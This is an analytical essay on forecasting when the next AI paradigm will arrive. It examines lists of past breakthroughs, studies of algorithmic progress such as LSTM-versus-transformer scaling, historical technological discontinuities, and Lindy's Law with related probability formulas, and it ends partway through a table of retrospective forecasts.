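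The evidence fits a more limited claim, that a breakthrough needs a method, data and enough compute together, and its date depends on whichever comes last. The method behind AlexNet existed decades before the ImageNet data, while much of the web text used to train transformers existed before the transformer. Morris expects the next paradigm to come from a data source that developers have not yet fully used, perhaps video or robots. He cites, with some caution, a figure of about 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute. On this view, the spacing of past papers is a poor guide to when the next breakthrough will come, and watching which data developers will soon be able to use would be more useful.

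### Recent events and memory

Breakthroughs on a list can seem to arrive faster and faster even if the true rate never changes. In his 2006 paper, Schmidhuber suggested that people and history books give about the same amount of space to longer and longer stretches of the past. The last two years might get one entry, the two years before that another, the four years before that a third, and the eight years before that a fourth. If breakthroughs arrived once a year throughout, the gaps between entries on such a list would still shrink towards the present.

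Alexander's dates fit this pattern closely. As of 2026, the last four breakthroughs he lists are 2, 4, 9 and 16 years old, so each is about twice as old as the one that followed it. The one before those should be about 32 years old. He lists nothing from that period, but the LSTM, at 29 years old, would fit. This doesn't prove that the acceleration is an illusion, because real acceleration would produce the same pattern.

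In 2003 Schmidhuber noticed that the major breakthroughs in computing seemed to come twice as fast each time: the mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable design two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working computers a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990. Extrapolating the pattern gave another revolution by 2015 and infinitely many by about 2040. Deep learning did take off shortly before 2015. But Schmidhuber also imagined a historian in 1525 extrapolating in the same way from printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. This historian would have expected the gaps between major events to shrink to zero in about 1540. Schmidhuber also admitted that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the 2040 convergence himself.

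There are many recent candidates for breakthroughs. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, describes November 2025 as an inflection point, particularly for programming, and notes that the title of best model changed hands five times that month. Anyone following the field then could reasonably have called it a breakthrough, but it may not appear in a history written in 2050.

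### Ancestors of the winner

Older lists show how hard it is to judge recent work. A 1999 course slide from the University of Washington lists the main events in neural networks as 1943 (a mathematical model of a neuron), 1962 (the perceptron), 1969 (Minsky and Papert's book), 1982 (John Hopfield's networks) and 1986 (backpropagation). Its entry for the 1990s is "machine learning and spiking networks". Spiking networks imitate the electrical pulses of real neurons and have played little part in LLMs. The slide omits the LSTM, which was two years old at the time, and convolutional networks, which were much older.

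Schmidhuber points out that a history of AI written in the 1980s would have concentrated on theorem proving and expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. One written in the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines and probability theory. Each would have given different dates for the breakthroughs. According to the programmer Glyph, whose account of AI hype Willison (2024) summarises, people since the 1960s have repeatedly announced a new mechanism as the way to true AI, found that it wasn't, and quietly kept using it under another name.

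Alexander is listing the landmark advances that led to LLMs, so he has good reason to leave out expert systems. But this means his 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron and deep learning is a gap in one family of methods, not in AI research as a whole. Researchers made advances throughout that period that they considered important, and some of them could still contribute to a successor. Gary Marcus, for example, wants to bring symbolic methods back.

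This omission makes the acceleration look stronger. The failed ideas of the 1970s and 1990s have already dropped out of the record, which lengthens the gaps between older breakthroughs, but it is too early to tell which ideas from 2022 and 2024 will drop out too. A fair comparison would either include the failed ideas or exclude everything too recent to judge, as the revised dates do by stopping at 2017.

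Lists of breakthroughs can include the same event but date it differently. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) dates the Neocognitron to 1988, nine years later than Schmidhuber does, and backpropagation to 1985. It also lists Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, as does the Washington slide. That book described a limit of existing networks but did not give researchers a new method, so counting it as a breakthrough is closer to measuring fame.

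### Advances of different sizes

The remaining bias comes from giving every entry the same weight. Alexander's list ends with what Khoja and Hiscott would call a standard breakthrough, so its final two-year gap doesn't measure the time between paradigm shifts. If we count only paradigm shifts, his dates from 2010 onwards contain one complete gap, the seven years from deep learning to the transformer.

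A more formal standard doesn't give a clearer answer. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) draws three criteria from the philosophy of science. A paradigm-shifting discovery has a major influence on later work, combines earlier knowledge in a novel way, and makes some of that knowledge obsolete. The transformer does well on all three, since it is a whole network built around attention and it displaced the LSTM. Training on human feedback was very influential, but it added a stage after pretraining and made little obsolete. AlexNet changed computer vision more than any other single system, and researchers soon stopped designing image features by hand. Most people date the field's largest breakthrough to AlexNet, yet it barely qualifies as novel because its architecture closely resembled LeCun's networks from 1989.

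Evans (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, counts three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and LLMs. Alexander counts the transformer and the LLM as one, which would reduce the total to two. Starting the period at a breakthrough also raises the apparent rate, because it includes AlexNet but excludes the long wait before 2012. Only two more of Evans's breakthroughs came after AlexNet, or one every seven years.

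Evans gives another reason to be careful with such averages. A breakthrough attracts researchers to its approach, so a larger field may explore fewer alternatives. A large breakthrough could then lengthen the wait for the next one, and the gaps between breakthroughs would not be independent.

### Counting without a list

In 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed using the base rate of AI breakthroughs to judge how soon continual learning might arrive. The writer wanted a separate rate for each of Khoja and Hiscott's breakthrough sizes, but knew of no empirical rates and thought there probably weren't any, because "breakthrough" is so vague. The Median Group, a research organisation, had compiled a much longer list of insights, but it also depended on someone's choice of what to include.

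Benchmark records don't depend on people's memories, since a computer can log every one. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) analyses 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine fields, from materials discovery to Formula 1. The AI portion covers 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. In all nine fields, the waiting times between records were heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long waits were much more common than if records arrived at random at a steady rate. Records also came in clusters, so a recent record made another one soon more likely but was little help in predicting records in the distant future. The total number of records grew ever more slowly as attempts accumulated.

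These records are not breakthroughs in Alexander's sense, because one may improve a score by a tenth of a percentage point. The slowing also applies to progress on a fixed task, whereas a paradigm shift often creates new tasks. But if larger advances cluster as records do, another wait as long as those of the twentieth century could follow the short gaps since 2017.

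## A few large breakthroughs or many small improvements

The dates of past breakthroughs help predict AI's future only if breakthroughs drive much of its progress. If most progress comes from thousands of small improvements, the 15-year gap between the LSTM and AlexNet is of little use for forecasting, because systems may have improved steadily throughout. For years people argued about the source of progress mostly by analogy, but researchers have since begun to retrain old architectures and measure how much compute each later idea saved.

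### Smooth curves and decisive ideas

Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training on human preferences, expects smooth progress, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a few insights to matter enormously. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect on the world. Christiano reasons that people will be trying hard to make AI useful, and that technology tends to improve in small steps when people work hard on it.

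Christiano thinks the transformer's effect wasn't big enough to make it an exception. Scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts English text, support his view. They improved at a roughly steady pace from at least 2014 through late 2017 and 2018, when the first transformer language models came out. But the Penn Treebank has only about a million words of training text, so its scores could easily miss an advantage that appears when models train on far more.

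A commenter on a related debate thought the transformer had that kind of advantage. He said hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because LSTMs gained little beyond that size. He argued that without the transformer, OpenAI would have built a larger recurrent network, seen little benefit and stopped. Christiano replied that nobody can observe what other researchers would have done, and that attention was already popular with LSTMs. He added that he would be surprised if a single idea made the difference between an algorithm that scales and one that doesn't.

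Yudkowsky's main example from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. He says it contained very little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. He concludes that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. Similarly, he says chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the environment.

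Christiano answers that, unlike developers, evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, so usefulness could rise abruptly. When he and Yudkowsky continued the argument with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano said that AlphaGo was a smaller jump than Yudkowsky thought, and that rapid progress was possible because people had invested so little in computer Go. This explanation allows for large jumps in neglected areas, which would include the search for a successor to the LLM if, as Scott Alexander says, the leading laboratories are neglecting it.

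Christiano and Yudkowsky found few near-term predictions to disagree on, since both expected most measured trends to continue. One exception was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this less than a 4% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but this is a single case, and it doesn't show whether one idea or many produced the result.

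The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about the same question in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as industry did, with each invention providing a starting point for others. He has since pointed out that a few papers in every academic field collect far more citations than the rest, and that this inequality is similar across fields when each paper's count is divided by its field's average. He therefore sees little reason to expect a few contributions to dominate AI more than they do other fields. But citations measure how often researchers mention a paper, and a heavily cited paper may not have improved any AI system.

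### What each idea saved

A compute-equivalent gain measures an idea's effect more directly. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 20, the new method's gain is fivefold. Anson Ho and colleagues used records of hundreds of language models to estimate that all new methods between 2012 and 2023 produced a combined gain of about 22,000-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where this gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, in which they replaced one part of the modern design with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed. They have revised the paper since its release in November 2025, and the figures here come from the later version.

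| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each stage | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Encoding word positions by rotation | Adding a fixed wave pattern for each position | 1.44× |
| A gated non-linear function (SwiGLU) | A simpler one (GeLU) | 1.17× |
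| Lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

None of these changes halved the compute required, and together they saved less than their individual figures imply. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since the original transformer predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 1.33-fold difference when they reversed all four at once. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much better modern engines are.

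Replacing the LSTM with a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Some innovations were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: about twofold for mixture of experts, up to threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, but the 22,000-fold estimate is still 290 times larger.

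### An advantage that grows with compute

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same collection of web text. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each architecture reached with a given amount of compute:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute and A is a constant. The estimated loss with unlimited compute is 1.9. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss above 1.9 falls as compute increases, and it was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's loss above 1.9, but only about 14% of the LSTM's.

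This small difference adds up. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer:

C(LSTM) ∝ C(transformer)^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C(transformer)^1.39

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute thus requires a roughly 24-fold increase in the LSTM's to match it, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The curves imply an advantage of about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

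A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. So the refinements in the table reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, whereas the switch from the LSTM changed how much developers gained from more compute. This is close to the case Christiano said would surprise him, though the LSTM also improved with scale, but more slowly.

Another gain came from correcting the balance between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use most additional compute for larger models. With 100 times the compute, their formula gives a model about 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about equally, which in this example means roughly tenfold each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction gave a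 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute.

Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total has to be calculated using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

| Source of gain | Factor | Base-10 logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
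| LSTM to transformer, using the 2020 balance | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360** | **3.53** | **100%** |

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88%. Dividing 352 by 3,360 would make no sense, because it would credit the transformer with only 10% of the gain and leave 90% for two much smaller factors, 3.7 and 2.6. The reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

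These shares cover only efficiency in the first stage of training. Over roughly the same period, raw training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, while the reconstructed gain in efficiency was 3.5 orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer contributed about a quarter of the combined gain. This split is somewhat artificial, because most of the transformer's 352-fold gain would not exist without the growth in compute.

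### Small models and a long extrapolation

The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Their largest run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token. The 2023 figure is therefore an extrapolation to about 65,000 times as much compute.

Over such a distance, a slight error in the slope greatly changes the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they held the constant A fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second range is less informative because fixing A also changes the losses they measured. In each variation, the transformer and the rebalancing accounted for most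 of the progress. The 72% figure is therefore much less certain than the claim that these two changes mattered most.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but very few have done this for LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs could reduce the difference. Similarly, plain gradient descent looked much worse than newer methods for training transformers until researchers found settings that removed most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also left out later variants of the LSTM.

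Other features of the experiment probably favour the LSTM. Both architectures trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and the LSTM's fixed-size summary would lose more information on longer texts. The measure also counts calculations instead of hours, so it doesn't reflect how slowly LSTMs run on graphics processors.

Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the scaling exponent, which describes how quickly loss falls with scale. Some, including one on machine translation, found that changing the architecture hardly affected it. A study of speech by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues later did for text. Ho's analysis suggests that the transformer's gain was about 60-fold, and another estimate puts it at 20- to 50-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both are roughly in line with the 77-fold figure for 2017.

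Whitfill argued in 2025 that the 22,000-fold total may be about ten times too high, because models with more compute also tended to use better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate in historical records. A corrected total of around 2,200-fold would be below the reconstructed 3,360-fold, leaving no missing gain to explain.

Training data could change this conclusion more. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, and they left the threefold estimate out of their 2023 total. One large comparison found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the new dataset it introduced was about ten times as efficient. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If they are right, the transformer's share of the gains up to 2023 is a poor guide to the years since.

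Estimates of the current pace also differ. The reconstructed total for 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.1-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues use threefold for recent years. The pace may have increased, but the two figures come from different methods and may not count the same improvements.

The study also leaves out reasoning models. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that the switch to these models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although each answer costs more to produce. That is a rough size for what Khoja and Hiscott call a standard breakthrough. The transformer's estimated gain at 2023 levels of compute was 35 times larger, which supports putting it in a different class.

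### Small on arrival

An advance whose value grows with compute can look minor at first and turn out to matter a lot years later. If the transformer was such an advance, Christiano could be right that benchmark scores showed no sudden jump in 2017, and Yudkowsky could also be right that one idea mattered far more than the rest. Most of the transformer's benefit came gradually, as developers built larger models.

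Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if nobody had any new ideas but developers kept training the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency relative to the LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year. A mixture-of-experts model would keep the same twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer throughout, so measured against that baseline there would be no progress. A chart that uses the LSTM as its baseline could therefore show smooth, rapid algorithmic progress long after new ideas had stopped.

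Alexander's advice to extrapolate from LLMs faces the same difficulty. The trend may look steady because one large idea from 2017 is still producing gains. If so, the trend doesn't show that another idea will arrive when those gains stop.

The result also casts doubt on small tests of new architectures. If the fitted curves are extended to smaller amounts of compute, the LSTM would beat the transformer below about 10¹³ FLOP. The exact number is unreliable, but it illustrates how a laboratory could reject a better design after testing it with too little compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of such algorithms as well as their use.

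Small experiments can still help if they measure how an architecture's advantage changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper scaling curve using models small enough to train on a few processors. By that standard, the hybrid that Merrill and colleagues tested looks like an ordinary refinement, since its advantage did not clearly grow with scale. But an extrapolation that can miss by a factor of ten in either direction is a weak basis for committing a billion dollars to a new design.

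### Jumps in other technologies

Large jumps could be normal in technology, in which case the transformer would be less remarkable. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020, looked for them in 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

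size of jump = (actual value − expected value) / previous progress per year

Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new device brings it to 800. At that rate it would have reached only 610, so the device is 95 years ahead of the trend.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, which AI Impacts calls substantial, and 15 had one of at least a century. Many of these jumps depended on patchy data or a debatable reading of the earlier trend. Only ten events produced robust jumps of a century or more, meaning ones that clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend. Those events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%.

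Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a large breakthrough. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a recently discovered source of energy, and the American government spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars to develop them.

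Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. AI research could produce a jump in the same way, for instance if a method of continual learning improved for years and then became good enough for an AI system to replace an employee.

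Whether an advance looks like a jump can depend on what is measured and which past trend it is compared with. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, cut the time for a short message from more than a week to hours, but it transmitted so slowly that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. The SS Great Eastern, an enormous ship of the same period, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a faster-than-exponential curve, which fits the earlier data on warships better.

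The 32% figure is a rough upper bound on how often technological trends contain a large robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that people had suggested or that looked likely to contain one, which tends to raise the figure, but it also examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Even in this favourable sample, large robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14% of each trend's total progress.

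Neither of the AI-related trends contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Chess programs had no such jump between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet's 2012 result was also too small. However, the baseline for AlexNet is weak because it rests on only two earlier years of competition results. The method also makes jumps harder to find in a fast-moving field, where the same improvement in a score represents fewer years of progress.

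In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably hadn't chosen them for their discontinuities. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four technologies, or 8%.

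His sample is fairer, but he measured progress more roughly, relying mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement. His entries are also very broad. "Aviation" or "robotics" covers many technologies over centuries, and a single jump anywhere in that history counts as a yes. An AI Impacts researcher pointed out that the rate for any one narrower technology should therefore be lower.

Sempere also estimated that, among technologies that had a big jump, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later, which suggests roughly a 1% chance per year. For AI he raised the estimate to about a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it does have one, 2% a year. He admitted he had no principled basis for the adjustment. A rate of 2% a year is far below the one-in-four chance that Alexander gives for a new paradigm within three years,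 but both estimates can be right because a paradigm shift need not cause a sudden jump in any measure.

The MOSFET, the kind of transistor used in nearly all modern chips, was invented in 1959. It was at first slower and less reliable than its main rival, but engineers could make it much smaller, and by the 1990s MOSFETs took up about a twentieth of the space. Sempere classed the MOSFET as a possible big discontinuity, even though the number of computations a dollar could buy kept rising at practically the same rate after its invention.

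## How forecasters turn past intervals into dates

Scott Alexander bases his estimate of a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years on one measurement, the nine years since the transformer. He turns it into a forecast with Lindy's Law, the rule that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Other forecasters count several advances, estimate what share of the necessary ideas researchers already have, or treat each year of AI research as a failed attempt to build AGI. These methods use nearly the same mathematics but give very different dates.

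### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The usual argument for Lindy's Law comes from Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. As Gott explained in *A grim reckoning* (1997), he knew little about East-West relations, so he assumed only that he had come at a random moment in the Wall's life. That gave him a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of it. If he was at the start of the middle half, eight years was a quarter of the Wall's life, and it would stand for another 24 years. If he was at the end, eight years was three-quarters of its life, and it had two years and eight months left. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between those two lengths of time, and it came down 20 years later.

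The same reasoning works for any length of time. Suppose something is a years old. It will last more than t further years if the part of its life that is already over is less than a/(a + t) of the whole. If the observer has come at a random moment, every fraction is equally likely, so

P(more than t further years) = a / (a + t)

*Against the Copernicans* (2007), a blog post critical of Gott, gives an equivalent formula for the chance that the future will last between r and s times as long as the past, 1/(r + 1) − 1/(s + 1). With Gott's values of ⅓ and 3, this is ¾ − ¼, or 50%.

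In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander applies the rule to the time a since the last advance of a given size. Setting a/(a + t) to 75% gives t = a/3, so the next such advance has a 25% chance of arriving within that time. Setting it to 50% gives t = a, and setting it to 25% gives t = 3a.

| Latest advance of that size | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
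| Transformer, 2017 (a = 9) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 (a = 16) | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander quotes the 25% and 50% figures but not the 75% ones, which show how little the rule narrows down the date. The same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the next advance like the transformer is more than 27 years away. Gott (1993) preferred a 95% range, which runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For a successor to the transformer, that range is 12 weeks to 351 years.

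### What the rule takes for granted

The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, found a gap in Gott's reasoning. Gott starts with the probability of seeing a given age if the total lifetime is known, and uses it to infer the probability of a given lifetime if the age is known. Probability theory allows that step only for someone who has said how likely different lifetimes are before learning the age. Gott's formula follows if each lifetime T gets a weight of 1/T, which makes a lifetime of 10 to 20 years as likely as one of 100 to 200. That weighting may be a reasonable way to express ignorance, but most people know more than that about whatever they want to forecast.

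Caves gives the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's formula gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Everyone knows roughly how long people live, so nobody would accept those odds.

Another of his examples is more relevant to breakthroughs. An excited atom that decays at random, after 20 minutes on average, has lasted 15 minutes so far. Gott's formula gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour. The correct figure is 5%, however long the atom has already lasted, because its chance of decaying in the next minute never changes. If AI breakthroughs arrive in this way and forecasters know the average rate, the nine years since the transformer don't change the expected wait for the next one.

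Gott's formula is also unreliable immediately after an event. The day after a breakthrough, *a* is one day, so the formula gives an even chance of another breakthrough within a day. A forecaster who applied the formula to chain of thought in the week of o1's release would have expected something equally important by the following week.

The moment of asking is often not random either. Gott accepted this and gave the example of a wedding. The guests are there because the marriage is beginning, so they can't use its age of a few minutes to predict when it will end. People who start to wonder about the next AI paradigm because the latest one has just impressed them have the same problem, and the rule will underestimate how long they will wait.

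A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that the rule gives too long a wait, because interest in the timing of AI grows as AI gets closer. If the number of people asking when AI will arrive keeps doubling until it does, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling. This argument depends on interest growing steadily until AI arrives. Interest also surged in the 1980s, and anyone who took that as a sign that AI was near was wrong by decades.

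### Alexander's defence

Alexander defended Lindy's Law in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published about a week before the essay on paradigms. He agrees that the best way to predict how long something will last is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it doesn't need the rule. He recommends it as a default "in conditions of true ignorance".

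To show why it makes sense there, he imagines a walker who knows nothing about geysers and passes one with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence. If the sign instead says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely (86% by Gott's formula). The time since the last eruption helps the walker predict the next one because he didn't know whether geysers erupt every few minutes or every few million years.

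In that essay he uses the rule to predict how long AI will keep improving, not when a successor to the LLM will arrive. He says most people date the era of scaling from 2019, so the default is seven more years of improvement, with a 22% chance that it ends in less than two years (2 / (7 + 2)). He calls the 2019 start date somewhat arbitrary and admits he doesn't know what the underlying probability distribution means for AI. He thinks people who reject the default should say what model they would use.

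This answer deals with both Caves's birthday party and the day after a breakthrough. Someone who knows that major advances in AI usually take years isn't truly ignorant, and shouldn't expect another one by tomorrow. But the same answer creates a problem for Alexander's own estimate. He lists the dates of six landmarks but uses only one to get nine years, even though the other five are also evidence of how often landmarks arrive.

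### Counting every advance

A forecaster can use the whole list by assuming that advances arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. If the rate were known, the chance of no advance in t years would be e^(−λt). Since nobody knows the rate, the forecaster averages this chance over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better.

A rate of λ produces n advances in T years with a probability proportional to λⁿe^(−λT). Before looking at the record, the forecaster can weight each rate by 1/λ, which treats one advance every 10 to 20 years as just as likely as one every 100 to 200. Multiplying the two gives each rate a weight of λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λt) with these weights gives

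P(none in t years) = ∫λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ / ∫λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λT) dλ = (T / (T + t))ⁿ

with both integrals running over all positive rates. When n is 1 and T is the time since the latest advance, this is Lindy's Law. So Lindy's Law is what remains of the method when a forecaster counts a single event.

On Alexander's list, three advances followed deep learning in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026: the transformer, chatbots trained with human feedback, and chain of thought. The median wait for the next one is the t that solves (16/(16 + t))³ = 1/2, which is 4.2 years. Starting from the multilayer perceptron in 1967 adds deep learning to the count but lengthens the period to 59 years, which raises the median to 11 years.

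| Advances counted | Number | Period | Median wait | Chance of one within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, chatbots, chain of thought | 3 | Since 2010 | 4.2 years | 40% |
| The same three and deep learning | 4 | Since 1967 | 11 years | 18% |
| Transformer only | 1 | Since 2010 | 16 years | 16% |
| Deep learning and transformer only | 2 | Since 1967 | 24 years | 9% |

These counts leave out the advance that opens each period. Including deep learning in the count from 2010 would give four advances in 16 years and shorten the median to three years. Lindy's Law has to include the opening advance, because otherwise there would be nothing to count.

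The dates of advances within each period don't affect the median, so many disputes about them don't matter. The revised list, which adds backpropagation and the LSTM and stops at the transformer, also has four advances after 1967, so it gives the same median of 11 years. The median depends much more on where the period starts and which advances are big enough to count.

Counting small advances along with large ones shortens the estimated wait, because each small advance raises the count without lengthening the period. The median of 4.2 years is the wait for the next advance of any size on the list, which might be only as large as chain of thought. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a change as large as deep learning or the transformer should count only changes of that size, and the median interval between those since 1967 is 24 years. Khoja and Hiscott have a better reason to use the shorter figure,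 because they expect a standard breakthrough to be enough.

Even they can't treat the 4.2-year median as the wait for continual learning, because the next breakthrough may solve a different problem. The median wait rises to 8.3 years if only half of the breakthroughs of that size would solve continual learning, and to nearly 17 years if only a quarter would.

Assuming a constant rate is also doubtful if growth in research effort has sped up discovery. A forecaster who thinks it has will prefer the count since 2010. But that count includes only three events, so a fourth in 2027 or a gap until 2035 would change the estimated rate a great deal.

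### If one advance is not enough

Demis Hassabis has spoken of one or two missing ideas, and the difference between one and two is larger than it sounds. The chance that fewer than two advances arrive in t years is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

P(fewer than two) = qⁿ × (1 + n(1 − q)),  where q = T / (T + t)

Based on three advances since 2010, the median wait for two more is about 10 years, compared with 4.2 years for one. The chance that two arrive within three years is 12%, compared with 40% for one. Based on four advances since 1967, the median wait rises from 11 years for one advance to 27 for two. When Lindy's Law is applied to the transformer, the median rises from 9 years to 22.

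The median more than doubles in each case because many waits of this kind are short and a few are very long, so the median wait is well below the average. Two short waits in a row are less likely than one.

The formula assumes that any two advances would be enough for AGI. If AGI needs two particular ideas, such as a method of continual learning and a way to learn from little data, the formula is too optimistic, because researchers could find several others first. But one idea might solve both problems, as Ilya Sutskever's diagnosis of poor generalisation suggests, and the formula would then be too pessimistic.

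### Would these rules have worked before?

Gott tested his formula on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day *Nature* published his paper. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within his 95% range. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reported a larger test on the 313 world leaders in power on the same day. The 95% range was right for 94.55% of them, assuming no leader would stay in office past the age of 100. One case was undecided.

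Results like these are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. The top of the 95% range is 1,521 times the bottom, so few outcomes fall outside it. For Britain's Conservative government, then 14 years old, the range ran from four more months in power to 546 more years. The formula will also do well on average even where age is no help in forecasting. If someone checks many decaying atoms at random moments, each with a history of earlier decays, the time since the last decay will be longer than the time to the next one in about half of cases, as the formula predicts. Yet the formula gives the wrong odds for nearly every individual atom.

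Testing the median at random moments between past AI breakthroughs is no better. In any completed gap, half the moments fall in the first half, when the remaining wait is longer than the time elapsed. The median is therefore too short exactly half the time, no matter how the breakthroughs were spaced.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* suggests making a new prediction every year, which is a harder test. The table shows these predictions for the years just before each advance on Alexander's list. Under Lindy's Law, the chance of an advance in the next year is 1/(a + 1). The constant-rate figures are based on the number of advances since 1967.

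| Year of forecast | What arrived the next year | Lindy's Law | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Deep learning | 2% | No answer (nothing to count yet) |
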